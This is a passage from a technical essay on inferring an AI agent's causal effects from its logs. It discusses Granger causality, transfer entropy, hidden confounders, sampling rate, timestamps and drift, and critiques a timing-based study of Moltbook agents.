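However, an agent can post irregularly on its own. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p at each wake-up. Its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group. It counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three quarters of them. If its probability of posting also changes over time, perhaps because some days' discussions suit its instructions better, it can score above 1 with no human involvement. Li acknowledges that varying interest or technical faults could affect timing, and that an operator could imitate the regular pattern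 by scheduling prompts.

To check the method, Li compared timing with two other possible signs of human influence: the content of the posts, such as promotional language, and the characteristics of the Twitter accounts that controlled the agents. Both associations with timing were very weak and not significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.42). Li interprets this as evidence that the three signals capture different aspects of agent behaviour. That may be right, but the result would look the same if timing had nothing to do with human influence. Li also had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so the paper relies mainly on a shutdown of the platform.

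After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours. (Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start date, but only the later date fits a 44-hour outage.) When it returned, 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first and that this validates the classification.

The shutdown seems to be much weaker evidence than that. The platform had reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one, even those that otherwise ran by themselves. An early return therefore shows that an agent had an attentive owner. Attentive owners may also prompt their agents more often, but the order in which agents returned doesn't show who decided what they posted.

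Li also uses the opposite order as support. In the days after the restart, 47.9% of active agents had regular timing, up from 9.2% around the peak before the shutdown. Li's explanation is that the regular agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. If either order of return counts as support for the classification, the shutdown can't test it.

The 87.7% could be an artefact of the gap left by the shutdown. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. Unless the calculation excludes the shutdown, agents that posted both before and after it will tend to look irregular, including many of those that returned early.

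Li's best-known finding is that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li traced six phenomena to their first posters and could classify the timing of four, three as irregular and one in the middle group. But only 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so if the four had been picked at random, there would be a 51% chance that none was autonomous.

Other evidence makes human involvement very plausible. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and another investigation found that anyone could post as any agent through the exposed database. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. This evidence supports Li's general conclusion better than the timing measure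 does, although it doesn't show what share of the posts involved people.

Moltbook also provides an example of a driver that would mislead a Granger test. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments Li collected, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes the pattern to a script that worked through the accounts in turn. If one account regularly came first, its comments would predict the other's, as if the first agent were influencing the second.

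### Links marked as undecided

A Granger value can't distinguish an effect from a hidden driver. Some causal discovery methods allow for hidden variables and leave a link undecided when the data don't settle it. The best known is FCI (Fast Causal Inference). It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when it finds the two independent, either outright or given some of the other variables. It then uses the pattern of independences to mark the ends of the remaining links:

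- x → y means that x causes y, although a hidden driver may affect both as well.
- x ↔ y means that neither causes the other, so a hidden driver must connect them.
- x o→ y means that y does not cause x. Either x causes y, a hidden driver affects both, or both are true.

Versions for time series treat each variable at each lag as a separate node and use the fact that later events can't cause earlier ones. For the forecasting agent, this means the next hour's visitors can't affect the forecast. The circle at the forecast's end of the edge remains, because it's impossible to tell from the log whether the forecast affects the number of visitors.

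The log can settle the matter if it contains something that affects the action and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the agent tosses a coin each hour, raises its forecast slightly for heads, and records the toss. There are three possible results:

- The toss and the number of visitors are independent. If the forecast affected visitors, the toss would affect them too, so the method marks the link ↔.
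- They are dependent, but become independent once the forecast is known. The method marks the link →, and in this case there is no hidden driver either.
- They are dependent even when the forecast is known. This happens if the forecast has an effect and there is also a hidden driver, and the method can't separate the two. An analyst who knows that the toss can reach visitors only through the forecast can still conclude that the forecast has an effect.

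Gerhardus and Runge (2020) introduced LPCMCI, a newer method for time series, in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*. FCI's tests often miss real links when each value in a series resembles the one before it. LPCMCI looks for likely causes early and includes them in its later tests, which makes real links easier to detect. Its marks mean the same as FCI's.

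Both methods allow for hidden drivers, but they still assume faithfulness. They would remove a real causal link at the start if applied to a controller like Kennaway's, whose output has no detectable correlation with the quantity it controls. The time-series versions also assume that the causal relationships stay the same throughout the record. Both methods need reliable tests of independence, which are hard to get from a short log with many variables.

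An undecided mark is less misleading than a Granger value of 0.68, but it doesn't show whether the agent or its environment caused the outcome. The link from action to outcome will probably be left undecided unless the log records some source of randomness in the agent's actions.

### When the log contains the whole context

Hidden common drivers are less of a problem for language-model agents than for central banks or nerve cells. A language model with fixed weights and settings calculates the probability of each possible action from its context, and a random draw then picks one, so events in the world can influence the choice only by changing the context. In Déletang and colleagues' equations for their much simpler agents, the world likewise affects the action only through observations and memory.

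A hidden driver can therefore affect the action only through the context. Among steps with exactly the same context, the driver can't change the probability of any action, so it can't produce an association between action and outcome. The analyst doesn't need to identify the driver or record the state of the environment. In the forecasting example, the advertising schedule is part of the context, and including it in both regressions reduces the Granger value to zero. On Moltbook, a complete record of an agent's context would include its operator's instructions.

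This argument is sound, and it makes the second premise far more achievable for a language-model agent than for an economy. But it requires the record to match what the model received, and logs often fall short:

- The logging software may cut off long tool results that the agent saw in full.
- The log may contain a standard system prompt that someone had edited. Suppose an airline tells its agent to offer more vouchers during a storm, and the log still shows the old prompt. Storms also lead to cancellations, so the vouchers will seem to cause them.
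- The log may give the address of a web page or file whose contents have since changed.
- The provider may replace the model, which changes the agent's behaviour without changing its context. If a tool changes on the same day, the two effects will be hard to separate.
- The action may not have come from the model at all, as when people posted directly from an agent's Moltbook account.

An agent's unlogged reasoning can also be a hidden common driver. Suppose an airline agent decides to finish a conversation quickly, and this decision stays in its context but is not logged. The agent then skips a check of the fare rules and later ignores a warning from the upgrade tool. Only ignoring the warning harms the customer, but in the log the skipped check will predict the harm too. This matters little for deciding whether the agent was responsible, but it can lead a developer to fix the wrong step.

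Even with a complete record, the analysis may not use all of it. A context can run to many thousands of words, so an analyst will usually replace it with a summary, such as the type of request or a score for the customer's mood. The forecasting agent shows how much a good summary can still leave out. Suppose the analyst has an imperfect measure of z and includes it in both regressions:

| Share of the signal's variance that the summary captures | Granger value | Estimated effect of the forecast (true effect: 0) |
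|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 91% | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The summary quickly reduces the Granger value but has much less effect on the estimated coefficient. The forecast is a very accurate record of the schedule, so the regression uses it to fill in whatever the summary leaves out. The summary removes the error only if it is much more accurate than the agent's own use of the signal. This is harder with capable agents, because they may act on details in the context that the analyst didn't think to include in the summary.

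Using the complete context brings the analyst back to the first premise, because the random draw is the only variation left in the actions. In the forecasting example, this draw is the error e, which has a variance of 0.01. After 1,000 hours, the standard error of the estimated effect is still about 0.32, so the analyst couldn't rule out a fairly large effect. A language-model agent's long contexts also almost never repeat exactly, so there may be no two steps with the same context to compare. If the log records the probability that the model gave each action, the analyst can use those probabilities in place of the full context.

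## Sampling rate and the clock of the log

The third premise in inferring an agent's effects is that the log has fine enough time resolution to show which change came first. Even a log that contains every relevant variable can miss the moments when those variables affected each other.

Suppose an agent makes a random adjustment x every second, which affects a sensor reading y one second later:

x(t) = e(t)

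y(t+1) = x(t) + u(t+1)

Both e and u have a variance of 1. Past readings don't help predict the next one, so the first regression has an error variance of 2. Adding the agent's last adjustment lowers it to 1, so the Granger value is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now suppose the logging software keeps only every other second to save space. The reading at second 2 depends on the missing adjustment at second 1, not on the one at second 0, so the Granger value is exactly 0. No analysis of this log could recover the effect, because a system in which the adjustments did nothing and the sensor had twice the noise variance could produce the same records.

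The software might instead add up the values in each pair of seconds. Each total of two readings then reflects one adjustment from the same pair and one from the pair before. Half of the covariance between actions and readings moves to lag zero, where it doesn't indicate direction because the log doesn't record which came first within a pair.

| What the log keeps | Granger value, action to reading | Where the covariance appears |
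|---|---|---|
| Every second | 0.69 | One step later |
| Every other second | 0 | Nowhere |
| Totals of two seconds | 0.16 | Half one step later, half in the same step |

With totals over a whole minute, 59/60 of the covariance would fall within the same minute.

### Skipped steps

Skipping steps is called subsampling, and adding up or averaging over intervals is called temporal aggregation. Gong, Zhang and colleagues give economic examples of each in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*. Money supply figures are usually readings at single moments, while gross domestic product is a total over a period.

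In a linear system, a regression on every k-th step estimates the combined effect over k steps. For the agent that rents server capacity, logging every second minute gives a coefficient of −0.2 instead of −0.5. The −0.2 is the correct effect after two minutes, but the Granger value drops from 0.22 to 0.03. An analyst would then need more than nine hours of log, instead of about half an hour, for an 80% chance of a significant result.

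An effect can also cancel out between recorded steps. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, describe two quantities that affect each other at every step:

x₁(t+1) = 0.6·x₁(t) + 0.6·x₂(t) + noise

x₂(t+1) = 0.6·x₁(t) − 0.6·x₂(t) + noise

Over two steps, x₂ affects x₁ by two routes, and their effects of 0.36 and −0.36 cancel. The effects of x₁ on x₂ cancel in the same way. In a log of every second step, each quantity therefore seems to depend only on its own past, and the noise terms are uncorrelated. A log of every third step would show both links again, with coefficients of 0.43, so a coarser log can be more informative than a finer one.

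Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, found something similar in a continuous model where one signal drives another after 30 milliseconds. As the interval between samples grows beyond the delay, the Granger value shrinks exponentially. The effect is also hard to detect at some shorter intervals, called "black spots", particularly just below 30 milliseconds.

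For a recording of fixed length, detection becomes impossible as the sampling interval approaches zero, because each prediction covers only a short time ahead and the regression needs many lags to cover the delay. The best interval was well below 30 milliseconds, but not zero. Barnett and Seth recommend trying a range of rates. An analyst who tries several rates also has to correct for the number of tests, since the best of many results tends to look significant by chance.

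Functional brain scans are far outside this range. Barnett and Seth put the scans' sampling interval at 0.5 to 3 seconds, compared with delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds between neurons. A causality estimate of zero from such a scan is weak evidence that one region doesn't affect another.

Choosing a good sampling rate requires some idea of the delay between cause and effect. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) simulated an effect with a delay of about 50 samples. Granger tests could not reliably detect it with fewer than 50 lags. With five lags, the test worked best when they thinned the data enough to bring the delay within five recorded steps. More recent discovery algorithms were also sensitive to these choices. Engineers can calculate a minimum sampling rate for reconstructing many signals, but nobody has yet found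 an equivalent for causal inference. Choosing a rate is easier for agent developers who can measure how long each tool takes.

### False and reversed links

Subsampling can also make an indirect effect look direct. Suppose an agent's command clears a cache in one step, and the empty cache slows a website in the next. If the log records only every second step, the command predicts the slowdown even when the analyst includes the state of the cache. The agent did contribute to the slowdown, so the error hardly matters for attribution, but it could mislead a developer deciding what to fix.

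Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016) explain in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* how such links arise when each step depends only on the step before and the log covers all the relevant variables. An arrow in the slow log then always corresponds to a real chain of effects exactly k steps long. But a variable's value at a skipped step can be a hidden common cause of two others, making them correlated at the same recorded moment.

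Barnett and Seth found no false link in the reverse direction in their two-signal model, though subsampling can create one in more complicated systems. With aggregation, a reversed link can appear in a very simple system. Suppose an agent ignores the outcome and changes its actions gradually:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + e(t+1)

y(t+1) = x(t) + u(t+1)

Both noise variances are again 1. The Granger value from outcome to action is 0 at full resolution and about 0.016 when the log records two-step totals. The agent's next actions depend on the second action in the last pair, but the log contains only the pair's total. The outcome total reflects the first action but not the second, so it helps separate the two. Given a long enough log, an analyst would get a significant result and might conclude that the agent was responding to an outcome it never saw.

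Granger warned in 1969 that if the sampling period is too long, a one-way effect can look like two variables affecting each other at the same time. According to Gong and colleagues' paper on aggregation, Breitung and Swanson found in 2002 that the results of Granger tests depend heavily on aggregation.

### What an analyst can recover

Knowing the true step length helps, but it often isn't enough. Suppose an agent and its environment each copy the other's last value, with some noise. After two steps, each value is back where it started, apart from the noise. A log of every second step therefore looks the same as one from an agent and environment that each repeat their own values and never interact.

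Danks and Plis (2013), in *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series*, studied this problem without assuming linear equations. According to Hyttinen and colleagues, they showed that several causal graphs can fit the same slow graph even if k is known and small and the data are unlimited. Hyttinen and colleagues' algorithm searches for all the graphs that fit. If the agent's action affects the outcome in all of them, the analyst can conclude that it does without knowing which graph is right.

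If a log keeps every kth step of a linear system, the 2015 method of Gong and colleagues gives a single set of coefficients, provided that k is known, the noise is non-Gaussian and some technical conditions hold. The noise between two recorded steps is a mixture of shocks from each skipped step. Different mixtures of Gaussian shocks can look identical, but non-Gaussian shocks leave a pattern that can be used to work out how they combined. The method was tested in simulations with two variables, heavy-tailed noise and 100 recorded steps, where the log kept every second step. Its estimated coefficients had a mean squared error of about 0.0007, compared with 0.013 for a method that assumed Gaussian noise and at least 0.088 for two methods that interpolated the missing steps.

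Their method can also choose k by testing which value best predicts data left out of the fit, and it chose correctly in all 50 simulated series. The later paper by Gong and colleagues extends the approach to averages with a known k, which are harder because each average mixes more shocks. For very long intervals, the delayed effects become entirely same-time effects. An analyst can then recover their direction from non-Gaussian noise if there is no feedback between the variables, but most agents respond to what they affect.

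In *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) report a method that recovers the whole causal structure without assuming a particular form for the equations. It uses a variable's later recorded value as a stand-in for its value at a skipped step. This can work only if the later value carries some information about the earlier one. The random adjustments in the first example don't meet this condition, so their later values can't serve as stand-ins.

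Kennaway uses a capacitor to show how completely a relation can disappear. The current through a capacitor is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. If someone varies the voltage, the voltage fully determines the current, and two voltage readings close together are enough to estimate the current. But a single voltage reading doesn't show whether the voltage is rising or falling.

Kennaway simulated a voltage that varied smoothly and at random, with no correlation between values more than one time unit apart. When he sampled it less than once per time unit, the voltage and current readings became practically independent. Transfer entropy would not detect the relation either, because there was no mutual information left, and recording for longer at the same rate would not help. An agent's log could have the same problem if it recorded only once a day how full a disk was and how fast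 it was filling.

### Turn numbers and clock time

The log of a language-model agent usually numbers its turns, where a turn is one call to the model and the tool calls that follow. Turn numbers are the right clock for working out what the agent could have known, because its choice in turn 8 can depend only on what was in its context by then, whether the previous turn ended two seconds or two days earlier.

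However, the environment can change between the agent's turns. Suppose an airline agent upgrades a cabin in turn 7, and a scheduled program overwrites the reservation a second later. The agent reads the reservation in turn 8 and finds an economy seat. If the log is ordered by turn number, the upgrade comes immediately before the economy seat, and the overwrite doesn't appear unless the log includes events between turns.

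Tool results can also arrive late. A refund might take ten minutes to fail, and the agent could take one turn or ten in that time. Suppose the reading in the first example responds to each adjustment after one to ten turns, with each delay equally likely. A linear Granger test with any number of lags now gives about 0.06 instead of 0.69, because the effect is spread across ten lags. If the log has an identifier that links each delayed effect to the call that caused it, the analyst can align them and recover the 0.69. For a refund with a fixed processing time, measuring lags in minutes instead of turns would also work.

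Parallel tool calls create a different problem. An agent might cancel an old booking and request a new one in the same turn. If the request fails because the flight is full, the analyst needs to know whether the cancellation had already freed the seat. The log may list the calls in the order the agent wrote them or the order they finished, but either could differ from the order in which they changed the database.

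Replacing turn numbers with clock times leaves irregular gaps. A lag of one entry might mean a few seconds during a conversation, a night after it ends, or four hours for an agent on Moltbook that posts each time it wakes. In the server example, if the gaps in the log are a random mix of half one-minute and half two-minute gaps, a regression that treats them all alike gives −0.35, which is wrong for both gap lengths.

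In *TimeGraph*, Ferdous, Hossain and Gani (2025) include irregular gaps in a set of simulated test data and warn that methods assuming equal spacing may fail on such data. But their published comparison of four algorithms uses only equally spaced data, so it doesn't measure how much the gaps reduce accuracy.

### Treating actions as events

A Hawkes process avoids fixed steps by modelling the rate at which events happen. Suppose an agent sometimes restarts a server, and the log records the exact time of every restart and alarm. The expected rate of alarms at time t is

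λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s) + Σ ψ(t − r)

Here μ is a constant background rate. The first sum runs over earlier restarts, at times s, and the second over earlier alarms, at times r. φ describes how much a restart raises the alarm rate after a given delay, and ψ does the same for an earlier alarm. Because ψ accounts for the alarms' own history, restarts Granger-cause alarms in this model exactly when φ is nonzero at some delay.

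For example, suppose the background rate is 0.2 alarms an hour, and a restart that happened h hours ago adds 3·e^(−6h) alarms an hour to it. Each restart then directly triggers half an alarm on average. Ten minutes after a restart, it adds about 1.1 alarms an hour. If an alarm sounds at that moment and there were no other recent events, the probability under the model that the restart triggered it is 85%.

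This approach handles irregular gaps and lets an analyst measure delays in minutes instead of log entries. Quiet periods count as evidence, because a restart followed by no alarm lowers the estimate of φ. However, the standard version only lets events raise the rate of later ones. Modeling an agent that prevents alarms requires an extended version in which φ can be negative.

The 85% also holds only if there is no hidden common driver, such as early signs of trouble that prompt the agent to restart the server but aren't in the log. And if the software rounds all times to the nearest hour, the order of events within each hour is lost again.

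Hawkes models and transfer entropy both need many events, as Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*. But a single airline conversation may contain just one upgrade and one complaint. Their alternative works with one pair of event sequences. It uses a language model to estimate how probable each sequence is, alone and given the other, and chooses the causal direction that makes the pair more probable. However, it assumes that one sequence causes the other, so it can't show whether an agent had any effect.

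### The timestamps a log needs

An agent's action can have caused a change only if it took effect before the change happened. An event in the environment can have influenced the action only if news of it reached the agent's context before the model chose. Checking both requires more than one timestamp per turn:

- when the software fixed the context and called the model
- when the agent issued each tool call
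- when each call took effect, for instance when the database saved the change
- when each result entered the agent's context
- when the outcome itself changed, as well as when someone or something detected it

Ignoring the last distinction can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a payment system fails at 14:02, a customer complains, and the agent restarts the system at 14:30. An hourly check records the failure at 15:00. If the log contains only the restart and the check, the restart comes first. If this happens regularly, restarts will Granger-cause the recorded failures, although the failures prompt the restarts.

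Timestamps from different machines can be compared only to within the difference between their clocks. If one server's timestamp for the cancellation is 30 milliseconds earlier than another's for the rejection of the new booking, and the clocks may be 50 milliseconds apart, the order of the two events is unknown. A sequence number that the database assigns to each operation would show the order without relying on either clock.

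## Behaviour that changes during the log

The fourth premise is that the agent and its environment behave the same way throughout the log, a property called stationarity. Granger causality and transfer entropy combine every step of the log into one estimate, which makes sense only if all the steps follow the same rules. If behaviour drifts, two unrelated series can look connected because both change over time.

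Economists encountered this problem in random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 values each and fitted a straight line to one against the other. A standard test at the 5% level found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. With five unrelated walks as predictors, it found one 96% of the time. The test assumes that the regression's errors are independent, but a walk that has risen tends to stay high for a while, so 50 of its values contain much less evidence than 50 independent ones.

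Longer records don't prevent spurious correlations between unrelated random walks. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) used distance correlation, a measure that also picks up nonlinear relationships. It averaged about 0.5 between unrelated walks, whether they had 50 values or 5,000. A shuffling test gave false positives for dependence in 94% of cases with 100 values, and in all 300 cases with 500 values.

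A Granger regression has some protection against spurious results because it includes the outcome's own past. McCallum argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that a careful researcher would notice and correct for the correlation over time in a spurious regression's errors. In simulations of several typical cases, this correction brought the rate of false positives close to the intended level. The protection may be weaker for an agent's log, because an agent's last action gives limited information about how its behaviour has changed, while a random walk's last value shows almost exactly how far the walk has drifted.

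### Two agents that stop acting

Suppose agents X and Y work on unrelated tasks, and a log records at each step whether each acted. In the first half of the log, each acts with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. In the second half, neither acts. The transfer entropy between them is zero within each half.

An analyst who pools the two halves gets a different answer. From Y's last action alone, the uncertainty about its next one is as follows:

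- If Y has just acted, which happens in a quarter of all steps, this must be the first half. Y's next action is a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit.
- If Y has not just acted, there is a 1/3 chance that this is the first half, so Y acts next with probability 1/6. The entropy is 0.65 bits.

The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.738 bits. Now add X's last action. If either agent has just acted (3/8 of steps), this must be the first half and the entropy is 1 bit. If neither has, the chance of being in the first half is only 1/5, Y acts next with probability 1/10, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. The average falls to about 0.668 bits, so

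T(X → Y) = 0.738 − 0.668 ≈ 0.07 bits

By symmetry, the transfer entropy from Y to X is the same. A log of 100 steps would usually be enough for it to be significant in a shuffling test. X's actions have no effect on Y, but they help to show which half of the log a step belongs to. The agents might have stopped for unrelated reasons, such as one finishing its task just as the other ran out of budget.

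Drift can also hide a real effect. Suppose someone reverses the wiring of the switch and lamp halfway through the record, so that the lamp lights when the switch is off. The transfer entropy from switch to lamp is 1 bit in each half. It is 0 over the whole record, using one past value of each, because the lamp is lit equally often after either switch position.

### Learning agents that never met

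*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) measures how often drift produces false links between learning agents. The agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. At first they explored by choosing actions at random. The share of random choices then fell steadily to its minimum of 2% at round 7,823 of 12,000.

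The agents played two games. In the public goods game, each agent decides every round whether to cooperate, knowing only how many agents cooperated in the previous round. In the coordination game, four learners move along a corridor, and the payoff depends on how many arrive together. For each of 100 random seeds, the researchers ran each game six times and tested 20 pairs of learners from different runs. Agents in different runs can't influence each other, so every significant result was an error.

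On the whole record, a shuffling test at the 5% level flagged all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and 1,999 (99.95%) in the coordination game. When the researchers dropped the first 8,000 rounds, the rates fell to 3.05% and 11.8%. The false links were weak, with a median of about 0.012 bits, but a threshold high enough to remove them all would also have removed 21.7% of the real links in a group of agents that did interact.

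The falling share of random choices caused most of the drift. The error rate stayed at 100% even when the share fell at a different rate for each agent, but dropped to 23.5% when the share was 2% from the start. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to changes in behaviour from the learning itself. They also got a 100% error rate from random sequences of zeros and ones, with no agents or game, when the probability of a one changed over the record, even if one sequence drifted up and the other down. Sequences with the same overall share of ones but no drift gave 5.8%.

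The coordination game's 11.8% probably has a similar explanation, at least in part. After round 8,000, a standard test still rejected stationarity for 43.2% of the series in that game, compared with 4.3% in the public goods game.

Papadopoulos and Psannis think the shuffling test is working correctly when it flags every pair as dependent. If two series drift, each helps to predict the other in the pooled record. But they write that "a statistically correct answer fails to answer the structural question" of whether any path leads from one agent to the other. The 0.07 bits in the example above is likewise a correct value for the pooled record, so more data or a better estimator would only measure it more precisely.

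### Keeping the drift in the comparison

The researchers tried several remedies. The table gives the share of unconnected pairs that each method flagged, which should be about 5%:

| Method | Public goods, one learner | Coordination, four learners | Public goods, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole record | 100% | 99.95% | – |
| Shift one series in time | 100% | 98.2% | – |
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.8% | 8.20% |
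| Condition on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |
| Shuffle within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |

Shifting moves one whole series along the record and wraps the part that runs off the end back to the start. This preserves the order of the agent's actions, so the researchers expected it to work. But *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) requires one of the two series to be stationary, and here neither was. In the example of the two agents that stop acting, shifting one series by a quarter of the record reduces the transfer entropy to zero. Only about one shift in forty gives a value as high as the real 0.07 bits, so the real value looks unusually high.

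To condition on training time, the researchers divided the record into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and added the block number to the conditioning set. They also shuffled actions only within blocks. This works if the block number accounts for the drift in behaviour. In the coordination game, behaviour kept changing for reasons other than the exploration schedule, and the rate stayed above 5%.

Within-block permutation keeps the original measure but shuffles each action only with others in the same block. If the blocks in the two-agent example are the two halves, every shuffled log still has a busy first half and an idle second half. The shuffled logs then also give about 0.07 bits, so the real value no longer stands out. An effect of one agent's action on the other's next action would stand out, because shuffling within a block removes the dependence between those actions.

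The method requires behaviour to be almost constant within each block. With four blocks, the researchers still had a false positive rate of 78% in the public goods game, and with eight, 16.5%. Every number they tried from 16 to 256 gave 5.5% or less. But when they made the probability of acting change noticeably within each block, the rate rose to 31.75%. Neuroscientists accept a similar condition when they test whether two nerve cells fire together. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* describes moving each impulse by a small random amount, which preserves changes in the firing rate if they are slow enough. An analyst therefore needs to know roughly how fast behaviour changes before choosing the blocks.

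Papadopoulos and Psannis also checked whether the methods could find real links, since a test that never flagged anything would have no false positives. They made one agent's recorded action copy the other's previous action with 4% probability. In the public goods game, within-block permutation detected 82.5% of these links, conditioning on training time 58.0%, and dropping the early rounds 48.5%. In the coordination game, within-block permutation detected 89.0% and conditioning 61.0%. Shuffling the whole record flagged every pair, linked or not, so it could not distinguish between them.

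Within-block permutation can miss slow influences. In another experiment, some agents ignored what they saw and gradually cooperated less, and the learners in the same run could observe this through the number of cooperators. Dropping the early rounds detected 57.5% of the real links, while within-block permutation detected 43.2%. The shuffled logs keep slow changes, so they also contain any influence that works through those changes. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent gradually gives shorter replies, and complaints gradually rise as a result. Within-block permutation would probably miss this effect, which the airline would want to know about.

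The researchers ran the test in the table's last column because a reviewer had asked about it. Their two games also differed in the number of learners per run, so they repeated the public goods game with four learners. All three main remedies then flagged too many pairs, so none of them is guaranteed to work. Dropping the early rounds gave the lowest rate, but its advantage over within-block permutation was small enough to be due to chance.

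Taking differences, as Granger and Newbold recommended for smooth economic series, reduced the rate to 5.0% in the public goods game. But the analysis then tests whether changes in one agent's behaviour predict changes in the other's. Granger and Newbold warned against treating differencing as a universal solution, and suggested fitting models to both the values and the changes.

### Drift in language-model agents

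A language-model agent has no exploration schedule, and its policy given its complete context normally stays the same throughout a run. But an analyst conditions on only a few past actions or a summary, and given only that information, the agent's behaviour can change a lot during the run.

One reason an agent's behaviour changes during a log is that its own history accumulates in its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became less accurate on individual turns as the number of turns grew. When the researchers edited the history to contain more mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, but accuracy also fell with length when the history had no mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps. Padding the context with extra text didn't significantly change the rate of decline, and shortening the context made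 it steeper. The papers differ on the effect of context length, but in both, an agent's chance of success depends on how far into the run it is.

The agent's choice of actions also changes. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes software agents that reread files and repeat failed tool calls more often as a conversation grows. If the environment also produces more errors late in a run, perhaps because a disk is filling up, rereading will predict errors whether or not it contributes to them. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from their original instructions can level off. When they do, an analyst could drop the turns before that point, if enough remain.

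Tasks also have phases. A coding agent tends to read files, then edit them, then run tests. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) labels each turn as locating code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix or other work, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13 finer categories. If two agents fix unrelated bugs but both read first and edit later, they would produce the same kind of false link as the two agents that stop acting.

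Conditioning on these labels doesn't solve the problem, because they come mostly from the actions themselves. A turn counts as fixing because the agent edited a source file, so every turn in that phase contains an edit. With no turns without an edit to compare against, an analyst can't estimate an edit's effect within the phase, and the first premise fails. Defining the phase from earlier turns only could avoid this.

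The model itself may change between runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of the 189 model services it checked hourly for more than four months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, a compressed version of the model or a new system prompt. The documentation may not help, because it can describe a different version from the one customers are using (*Silent Updates*, 2026).

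Users change the settings as well. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that raising a coding agent's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest added 23 actions per run. More than half of these were exploring and reading, while the number of formal tests hardly changed. Pooling runs with different versions or settings creates the same problem as pooling the two halves of a record.

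*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that stable averages over a population can hide changes in individual agents' policies during a run. However, the false links that Papadopoulos and Psannis found required drift in both series, so a drifting environment won't create a false link by itself if the agent's behaviour really is stationary.

### Remedies for short logs

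The learning agents played 12,000 rounds, but a coding agent may take only a few dozen actions in a run. With 40 steps and a yes-or-no action and outcome, the transfer entropy would have to be about 0.17 bits for an 80% chance of a significant result. The links that within-block permutation usually found in the 12,000-round records were around 0.001 bits. Splitting 40 steps into blocks makes links even harder to detect, because shuffling a block in which the agent does the same thing every time changes nothing, so that block contributes nothing to the test.

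Analysts will therefore usually have to combine runs. Changes between runs are easier to handle than changes within a run, because the analyst can restrict shuffling to runs with the same task, model version and settings. This requires the log to record the model version, or at least the dates of any suspected changes.

To handle drift within runs, Papadopoulos and Psannis estimated transfer entropy across 30 or 50 runs at each round, instead of pooling rounds, and then averaged the results. For the shuffled data, they swapped which run supplied the first agent's actions, so every series kept its own drift. The method wrongly flagged 1 of 30 unconnected pairs in the public goods game and 2 of 30 in the coordination game. Thirty tests per game are too few to show that it beats the other remedies, but it clearly avoids the near-100% failure rate.

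Language-model runs are harder to line up. At turn 10, one agent may be editing while another is still reading. A fast run may reach both its edits and its test failures early, which makes the two correlated across runs even if the edits didn't cause the failures. Matching runs by phase would help, provided the phase labels don't depend on the action under study.

Neuroscientists have tested a similar remedy on recordings of a few hundred trials. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated nerve cells whose firing rates followed random walks unrelated to an animal's task. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action, when chance would produce about 10%. Doubling the number of trial blocks didn't reduce the error, and within-block permutation didn't remove it. The remedy that worked was comparing each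 cell's link to behaviour in its own session with its links to behaviour in other sessions. In real recordings from rats, this reduced the share of apparent value cells from 32% to 3.6%.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, applied the same test to their recordings and still found more value cells than expected by chance in several brain areas. They also warned that swapping sessions may be too strict when the sessions share a structure, because behaviour from another session then resembles the real behaviour and the test can miss a true link. Runs of one agent on one task may resemble each other even more closely. If an agent deletes the same file at turn 12 of every run and the software tests fail at turn 13, swapping runs changes nothing, so the comparison will find no effect.

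## Influence, control and goals

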